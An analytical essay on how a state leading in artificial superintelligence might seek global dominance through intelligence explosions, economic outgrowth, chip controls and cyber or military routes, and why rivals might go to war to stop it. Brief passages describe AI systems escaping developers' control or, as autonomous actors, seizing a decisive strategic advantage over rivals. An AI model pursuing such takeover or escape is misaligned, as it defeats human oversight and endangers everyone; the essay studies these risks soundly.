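# Superintelligence and War: How a State Might Seek Global Domination, and Why Rivals Might Fight to Stop It

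## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in every strategically important field, from weapons research to diplomacy. Nobody has built it, but philosophers and AI researchers have asked for more than a decade what would happen if one state built it well before the others, and scholars of war have recently joined them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the RAND Corporation, brings together specialists in AI and national security to discuss what could make an AI race unstable and how it compares with the arrival of nuclear weapons.

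In the scenario, one state, or the companies on its soil, gains a lead in AI and widens it by using its AI to do AI research. The lead brings faster economic growth and better weapons. The state's government then becomes able to dominate every other state, or close to it, and tries to do so. Rival governments foresee this and can give in, threaten to sabotage the leader's project (a policy its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), or go to war while they still have the means to fight. Even a limited strike on the leader's data centres could grow into a war between nuclear powers.

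Any link in this chain could fail. Spies might steal the leader's secrets, the new weapons might work less well than expected, or the leader's government might choose restraint. But such a failure would not necessarily prevent war, because rivals will attack if they believe that the leader is about to gain an overwhelming advantage, even if it never does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states could be quick to launch their nuclear weapons in a crisis if they fear a disarming first strike, even if that fear is unfounded.

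Most writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, and their shares of AI hardware support this. According to Segal (2026), in *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

### Superintelligence, and how far AI has come

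Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the milestone that most people expect before ASI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions differ on how far ASI lies beyond AGI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that ASI might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) found that experts use the term in two senses: AI that surpasses the brightest individual minds in all domains, and AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence. The difference matters in a contest between states, because an AI smarter than any one scientist would still face a rival's entire research establishment. Copying narrows the gap between the two, since a state that can run one such system can run a great many if it has enough chips.

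Estimates of when AGI might arrive have moved earlier. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. Segal writes that superintelligence could come in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, but adds that it "is not a given".

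As of December 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on their own) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by the research group METR showing that the tasks AI systems could complete on their own grew from 30 seconds' work in March 2023 to 15 minutes' work by February 2025. The leading labs are holding back models stronger than the ones they sell. Systems that solve hard mathematical problems are superhuman in some areas, but no known system meets the definition of ASI, which would have to be superhuman in every area that matters in a struggle between states. Rendall and colleagues call ASI "only a theoretical possibility" for now.

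### Decisive strategic advantage

The scenario's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) quotes a definition of it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". Sotala discusses an AI that holds this advantage and acts for itself. In the scenario of war between states, the holder is a government that commands the AI, though whether any government could do so is a separate question.

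The idea of a decisive strategic advantage is older than the phrase. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its makers would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better successor. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and from 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, warned that the process might take days or hours. Bostrom (2005) added the political side in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to stop any threat to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom considered the possibility that a single state might gain a decisive technological lead, for example through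 superintelligence, and use it to harm everyone else or take their resources. He also anticipated part of the war scenario, warning that forcing a singleton on a world of several strong powers could be costly and risky, and that trying to prevent one could be too.

Complete world domination is hard to test for, so Pimpale proposes a lower bar. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. Bostrom distinguished having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale combines the two, arguing that a weapon too monstrous for a particular government ever to use gives that government no advantage. The new definition also doesn't require conquest, since a leading actor could halt its rivals' research by threat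 alone and leave them independent.

The usual candidate for a state that has held such an advantage is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Grace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant argued that a United States without scruples could have bombed Soviet cities, replenished its small stock of bombs and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few more cities might only have led it to send its troops across the rest of Europe. The argument can't be settled, but it shows that domination takes much more than a monopoly on the best weapon.

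Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the same discussion, thought that very fast gains in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the rest of the world. Without such gains, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Pimpale applies this point to today's language models and, extrapolating from them, expects progress from human level to strong superintelligence to take months or years, rather than the hours or weeks that earlier theorists imagined. Several projects might then make that progress at the same time, with none far ahead of the others.

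### Deterrence, prevention and the security dilemma

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the study of war, and most of it from the Cold War.

States have no world government to protect them or enforce their promises, so each looks after its own safety. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, often without anyone intending it. This problem is called the security dilemma. For example, the American atomic bomb pushed the Soviet Union to build its own, which put the United States in a danger that had not existed before. Good intentions do little to solve the problem, because a government that means no harm today cannot credibly guarantee that it will mean none in ten years. Theorists call this the commitment problem. In an earlier article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978),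 Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when they would lose little by being cheated. A state cheated over ASI could lose its independence, so by Jervis's argument this is near the hardest case for cooperation.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker with retaliation that would do more damage than the attack could gain. The threat works only if enough of the victim's weapons survive the attack to strike back, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. In a 1961 budget message, reprinted in part by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), President Kennedy said that enough American forces had to survive a first strike, get through the enemy's defences and "inflict unacceptable loss". Three years earlier, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had warned against judging deterrence by the number of bombs on each side, since one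 obsolete bomb could destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground.

The American B-17 bombers in the Philippines in 1941 show what happens without such a capability. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a lecture course, recounts that American planners hoped the bombers would make Japan hesitate. But the bombers, lined up for take-off, were an easy target that invited attack, and the Japanese destroyed them before they could retaliate.

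Pimpale notes that deterrence holds only if leaders are able and willing to order retaliation, the weapons survive to carry it out, and the retaliation does damage the attacker cares about. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear-armed state would require removing at least one of these conditions.

Strategists also distinguish pre-emptive attacks from preventive wars. A government launches a pre-emptive attack when it thinks the enemy is about to strike. It starts a preventive war when no attack is in sight but it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight now than later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War of Fog* gives Israel's attack on the Arab armies massed against it in 1967 as an example of pre-emption, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as an example of prevention. International law leaves some room for pre-emption, but the legal case for prevention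 is far weaker. An attack on a rival's AI programme would nearly always be preventive, because training a model does not mean that an armed attack is imminent.

In the late 1940s and early 1950s, Pimpale recounts, several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted to wage a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear force. They knew they were running out of time to act, as a state behind in AI might. The proposal never got beyond a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the likely death toll, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

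Eisenhower was describing total war, in which states commit all their resources and attack the enemy's whole society as well as its armed forces. The standard example is the Second World War, when states turned their economies over to arms production and bombed cities. A total war between today's nuclear powers would include nuclear weapons.

### A race with three endings

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to fit these ideas together. Its four co-authors work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. They work out what each state will do from what it wants and can see. Under their assumptions, the superpowers race to ASI, and the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower achieves permanent global dominance; the states that are behind, facing defeat,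 attack the leader's AI programme and start a war between major powers; or the developers lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over its own future.

These bleak outcomes rest on strong assumptions. The co-authors assume that no international arrangement stops the development of dangerous AI. They also assume that AI comes to automate the key bottlenecks of AI research, after which a single factor, how good a state's best AI is at improving AI, drives every strategically relevant capability. Finally, they assume that a state can turn this ability into overwhelming military force. The outcome that ends in war also requires that the laggards can tell what is going on. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader hides its programme badly, the laggards will at some point realise that they are going to lose and have one last chance to prevent it.

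Some of these assumptions have more support than others. AI already does a good deal of the engineering that goes into new AI, and Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. States that are behind might well see the danger in time. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that China would probably be able to notice and respond if the development of superintelligence took months or years. The military assumption has much less support. Nobody has seen a lead in AI research give a state the power to disarm a nuclear rival, and the IAPS analysis predicts that a state would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence even with ASI.

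Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the laggards would act. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to picture the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They allow that a visible intelligence explosion could change policymakers' minds.

Dominance and loss of control differ in whether the winner can keep command of what it has built. In their survey of doctrines, Amadori and colleagues found that people who expect one state to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether anyone will learn to control ASI in time. A third camp expects AI to replace much human labour without upsetting the relations between states, so none of the three endings follows from its view. Katzke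 and Futerman use the premises that the first two camps share to argue against racing. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that the assumptions that make a race to ASI look worthwhile also imply a high risk of war between great powers and of losing control.

AI progress might instead level off before AI can decide a conflict between superpowers or escape human control. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues don't forecast this case in detail, because no single factor would determine the outcome, but they list its dangers. Persuasive AI could produce huge amounts of propaganda tailored to each recipient, which would particularly threaten democracies. Automation could push unemployment to unprecedented levels and concentrate power among very few people. Middle powers, states with real influence that cannot compete at the frontier of AI, would lose diplomatic leverage as companies based in the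 superpowers took over large parts of their economies. The co-authors also think that AI well short of superintelligence might still produce weapons that undermine mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

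## How a small lead in AI could become economic dominance

A state that is a few months ahead in AI would at first have little advantage over its rivals beyond better software. To dominate them economically, it would have to extend its lead faster than they could close it, and use its better software to produce more factories, energy and goods. Most writers expect the lead to grow through an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965.

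### When AI does the research

AI companies already use their models to write code for new AI systems, find more efficient algorithms and run experiments. Each improvement makes the next round of research more productive, because the improved models do part of the work. But each round also uses up some of the easier ideas. Whether progress accelerates or slows depends on which effect is stronger.

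The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics. Ord takes a standard equation from the economics of growth, in which the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on how hard new ideas are to find. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour equals the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software, A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

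C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers rarely make twice as many discoveries. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Each gain in efficiency raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if β is larger, although the software still improves in the second case. With illustrative values of 0.8 for λ and 0.5 for β, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 23 percent. With the values swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 19 percent.

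Taken literally, the accelerating case means that A reaches infinity on a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a toy version in 1985. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, until computers become infinitely fast after four years. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because the time each round of research takes can't keep shrinking toward zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. If each round has some minimum length, only a limited number of improvements can happen before any given date.

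Ord finds a less extreme path more plausible. Growth would speed up while AI takes over from human researchers, settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate once the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit of hardware, data or algorithms.

While AI was improving, it would be hard to tell which path it was on. Suppose capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Those figures would fit a path that reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that they would also fit one that never does. Without strong assumptions, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. A rival government would be even less certain, because it would have less data than the companies doing the research.

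The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth is likely to fade long before AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Very fast growth often looks permanent while it lasts. In 1960, a well-known model projected the growth of world population forward and arrived at an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad holds that a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect a slowdown:

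- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and chipmakers kept up their pace of improvement only by devoting far more labour and capital to it. AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.
- One bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of the work can go infinitely fast and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole becomes only ten times faster.
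- Research on hardware runs into physical limits, including energy, heat and the size of atoms.
- Exponential increases in computing power have bought only linear gains in performance at chess, protein folding and weather prediction.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because whether progress seems fast or slow depends partly on the scale. Researchers measure chess programs by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Ord points out that linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The evidence about ideas is better and bears directly on β. But it comes mainly from hardware, drugs and farming, and doesn't settle whether β exceeds λ in AI software.

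Thorstad's bottleneck argument would also allow a tenfold speed-up in research. This is far short of an intelligence explosion, but Ord uses the same figure to show how research could become dangerously fast without one, with a decade of progress every year. Such a speed-up may be enough for a state to outpace its rivals.

AI researchers are split on how much AI could speed up technological progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them how likely it is that one argument is broadly correct, namely that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance at 41 to 60 percent, an estimate that has hardly changed since 2016.

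### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose the laggard follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. If AI capability, on some measure, doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the laggard. If it doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as capable. The same six-month lead therefore gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If progress speeds up tenfold, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. This is why Ord warns that self-improving AI would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely, even against a rival only a few months behind.

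A mild version of this has already happened. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A six-month lag equals 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one.

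If progress levels off, a laggard that faces the same limits as the leader reaches the same plateau six months later, and the gap closes. A lead of a given length is therefore worth most while progress is fastest, and a leader that wants to keep its advantage has to convert it into something more durable before the plateau.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could use a small lead in AI to increase the size of its economy. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson (2025) asks whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

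In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on building more labour, which would produce more output and pay for still more labour. Growth would itself speed up, and a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. A simple equation describes this:

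Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the economy's starting size, Y(t) is its size after t years, and k is a constant that sets the pace of growth. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its size. With k = 0.02, an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 2 percent a year, and an economy of size 0.5 starts at 1 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
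|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 45 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |
| 49 | 50 | 0.98 | 98% |

The larger economy starts at twice the size of the smaller one, and after 45 years it is eleven times as large as the smaller one. At year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so the model must break down before then. The smaller economy follows the same curve, 50 years behind.

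If a rival follows the same growth curve six months behind the leader, instead of 50 years, the two economies stay close for decades. After 45 years, their outputs are 10 and 9.1. The leader does not reach twice the rival's size until year 49.5, when its output is doubling in three months. A lead of a few months in AI can therefore produce economic dominance through this kind of growth alone only if growth becomes extraordinarily fast, or if the lead first gives the country a much larger share of world output.

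Davidson thinks growth could become that fast. At the limits of technology, output might double within weeks. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings would take about a year to double. A note later added to the essay says this might happen faster if AI had already been through an explosion in its software. If a company acquired $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital and doubled its holding every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson finds it "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world, but would bet against it.

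Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. One source of doubt is the growth theory behind Ord's equation. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 version, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers cannot sustain even exponential progress. If a country could manufacture labour, the number of researchers would no longer be fixed, but other bottlenecks would remain. The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues argue that one slow step limits the whole process. Their argument applies more strongly to an economy than to software, because someone still has to mine the materials, build the plants and generate the power. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight, but treats the more modest economic forecasts as a separate question that deserves serious attention.

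### Trade and foreign suppliers

The simplest objection to Davidson's model is that its equation treats each country as if it grew alone, when countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at the same time and all the others formed a trading bloc, the bloc would have the remaining three-quarters. It would start out growing three times as fast as the United States and would outgrow it. A country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

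Davidson thinks a leader in AI could become economically dominant, and compares it with industrial Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio between the country's output and everyone else's, since a country that already has a quarter of world output can't multiply its share by eight. The ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the country 73 percent of the total. The comparison shows that a technological lead can change a country's share of world output on this scale. It offers less support for permanent dominance, since other countries industrialised too and Britain lost its lead.

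The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they could meet the condition without any one country repeating Britain's rise. China could also pass the halfway mark if it led in AI, particularly if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

A leader that cut itself off would still need things that only foreigners make. No country can produce advanced semiconductors by itself. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output by two-thirds. If the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would keep that share afterwards, and an economy that doubles every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. The leader could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get trade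 terms that preserve its advantage.

This reply depends on growth already being very fast. In the worked example, cutting the larger economy from 10 to 3.3 in year 45 would set it back ten years, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. The reply also assumes that the break hurts both sides equally. A leader that loses its only source of chipmaking machines could suffer more than the countries that make them.

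### Copying, theft and precedent

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that laggards could catch up by copying, since they can buy, take apart or steal technology that the leader has to discover. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. AI has followed the same pattern. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer a question. The graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

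Ordinary business would spread the technology further. American AI companies would have plenty of machine intelligence to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Suppose an American system is used to design better robots at a German factory. Germany then has both the robots and the factory that makes the next generation. The American government could ban such sales, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Shutting out other democracies would also be unpopular with many Americans.

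Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. Davidson thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states, or that China would lead a similar bloc.

Stealing a model would be the quickest way to catch up. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model without paying to train it. Davidson considers both spies and hackers hard to stop. But a thief still needs chips to run the model. If research labour is compute multiplied by efficiency, as in Ord's equation, a successful theft makes the two sides equally efficient but leaves the gap in compute unchanged. By Segal's figures for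 2025, the United States had five times China's computing power for AI. If λ were one-half, the United States could do AI research a little over twice as fast as China with the same model, assuming each country could use all its chips for that research.

Countries might also refuse to join a bloc because they foresee that some of its members could later form a smaller bloc without them. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop its own regions from breaking away. Members might also use AI to make binding promises, but nobody has shown how that would work, and without it an alliance faces the commitment problem.

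### Resources in space

A country that outgrew the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson argues it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could harness the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials.

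The effect of expanding into space depends on how countries would divide the solar system's resources. If each took a share in proportion to its economy, a country with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of the resources, and a temporary lead would become permanent. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 percent of output might get more than 90 percent. Davidson leaves open which is more likely. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they saw this coming, unless the leader convinced them it would respect their independence. This step would also come late in the sequence, since it requires industry in space on a scale that nobody is close to building.

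### How long leads last now

Growth of this kind has not begun, but the gap between American and Chinese models gives some idea of how long a lead in AI lasts. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months because they came from different tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and the leading American model 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. CAISI's figure is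 the better guide because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which tests to report. However, CAISI is an agency of one of the two competing governments.

The gap looks smaller when it is estimated in percentages. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. These percentages are a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, because two models that both get nearly everything right on a test will show almost no gap, even if they are far apart on harder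 work.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (programming what users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). American models kept a large lead in cyberattacks, which matter more to a military. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American testing institutes a week after the release, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models got beyond step 28. These comparisons may understate the leader's advantage because they leave out the stronger models that the leading labs have not released.

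Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation. Distillation depends on having a better model to copy, so it can shorten a lag but is a poor way to take the lead. The leader can also make distillation harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because American companies had got better at blocking distillation.

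Technology also spreads because companies give it away. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release, so that anyone could run and modify it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best models with published weights have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average. A state whose companies publish their best work would find it very hard to keep a lead.

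### Chip controls

A rival that copies a method or a model still needs chips to run it, which is why the United States has concentrated on hardware. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In January 2026, however, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some powerful chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presuming they will refuse them.

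The earlier rules left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a data centre in another country. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that they will be diverted, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. BIS (2026) describes the aim as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments.

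It is too early to measure the effect, but people at the Chinese companies expect it to be substantial. Anonymous sources told The Business Times that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI's delayed flagship could slip into 2027 or later. If these forecasts are right, the rule will lengthen the American lead, and each month of lead is worth more now than it was two years ago.

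Chip controls also push Chinese companies to build capable models with fewer chips. In late November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), and said that a new design let it match models three or four times its size. In Ord's equation, this raises A, which partly makes up for a shortage of C. If the design works as well as Z.AI says, American labs can adopt it too and run it on far more chips.

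## How a lead in AI could become military superiority

Outgrowing the rest of the world would take years, and rivals could watch it happen. A state with a lead in AI might gain military superiority sooner by using its AI to break into enemy computers, design new weapons, run large robotic forces, outwit enemy commanders or turn foreign citizens against their governments. All of these methods need more than AI, and rivals would try to respond before the leading state was ready.

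To assess a route to military superiority, Pimpale proposes asking what materials it needs, how long an attacker would need to control the AI to complete it, and what could counter it. The answers differ widely. For example, a cyberweapon needs only a computer, while a nuclear weapon needs uranium or plutonium. Pimpale also expects the first dangerous weapons that AI produces to be ones people already think possible, because those would be the easiest to develop. People can imagine a weapon long before it is built, as H. G. Wells did when he described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone made one.

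### Attack, defence and lag

Strategists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add the attacker's head start to it in a model of what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The model compares three lengths of time: the time the leader needs to prepare and carry out an attack (AT), the time the laggard needs to prepare a defence (DT), and the time by which the laggard trails (LT). The attack succeeds if

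AT < LT + DT

If attack and defence take equally long, the leader wins, because the laggard starts later.

In practice nobody knows these times exactly, so the model can also treat each as an average with some spread. In one example, the attack takes 30 days on average, the lag is 15 days and the defence takes 3, so the laggard is ready after about 18 days, 12 days before the attack. The standard deviations are 3 days for the attack, 3 for the lag and 1 for the defence, so the gap between the two finishing dates has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The attack succeeds only if the gap falls short of its 12-day average by at least 2.8 or so standard deviations, and the chance of this is 0.3 percent. If the lag is 30 days and everything else stays the same, the laggard is ready three days too late on average, and the chance of a successful attack rises to about 75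 percent.

The leader also has to beat every rival that could stop it. If it has a 75 percent chance of beating each of three rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all three is 42 percent.

The leader's decision to attack also depends on how bad failure would be. Suppose it values victory at 1, the status quo at 0 and a failed attack at -1. Attacking then makes sense at any chance of success above 50 percent. If it values a failed attack at -99, the chance has to be above 99 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Between nuclear powers, that penalty could be the loss of the attacker's cities.

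The actors in this model are AI systems pursuing their own goals, and states differ from them in ways that mostly help the defender. The simple version of the model assumes that the laggard can't start preparing its defence until its AI has caught up. A real state already has armed forces, spies and network defences, and can start preparing as soon as it sees the danger. An attack in the model also permanently disempowers its victim, which very few attacks on states have done.

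### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are probably the quickest route, because AI can do most of the work and the attacker has little to manufacture. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) of RAND asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. He described a possible "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks of its own. The attacker would still need good intelligence about the enemy's networks, and conventional forces ready to exploit the disruption before the victim restored its systems.

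When both sides invest more in finding software flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same number of them. If each finds 10, the attacker can use about 9, because the defender has missed those and so hasn't repaired them. If each finds 50, the attacker can use about 25. The number falls back to about 9 if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. An article in War on the Rocks calls this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and suggests that it can help predict shifts in many areas of conflict. The defender is much worse off if it finds far fewer flaws than the attacker. If the attacker finds 90 and the defender 10, the attacker can use about 81.

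AI could also help defenders write software with fewer flaws. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), a RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues, examines this possibility. According to *The Next War Will Be Won*, ScienceBlog's summary of the report, they think AI could begin to reverse the attacker's present advantage, but warn that an enemy who compromised a network's AI security monitor would have free access to the whole network. Governments can also use simpler defences, such as keeping vital systems off the internet and having spare means of communication. These take time to install, so a government has to start before the attack.

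Cyberattacks make poor threats because they depend on secrecy. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. If a leading state proved it could disable a rival's networks, the rival would learn what to repair. The leading state would therefore have to use the weapon to benefit from it, and soon, before the rival found the flaws itself.

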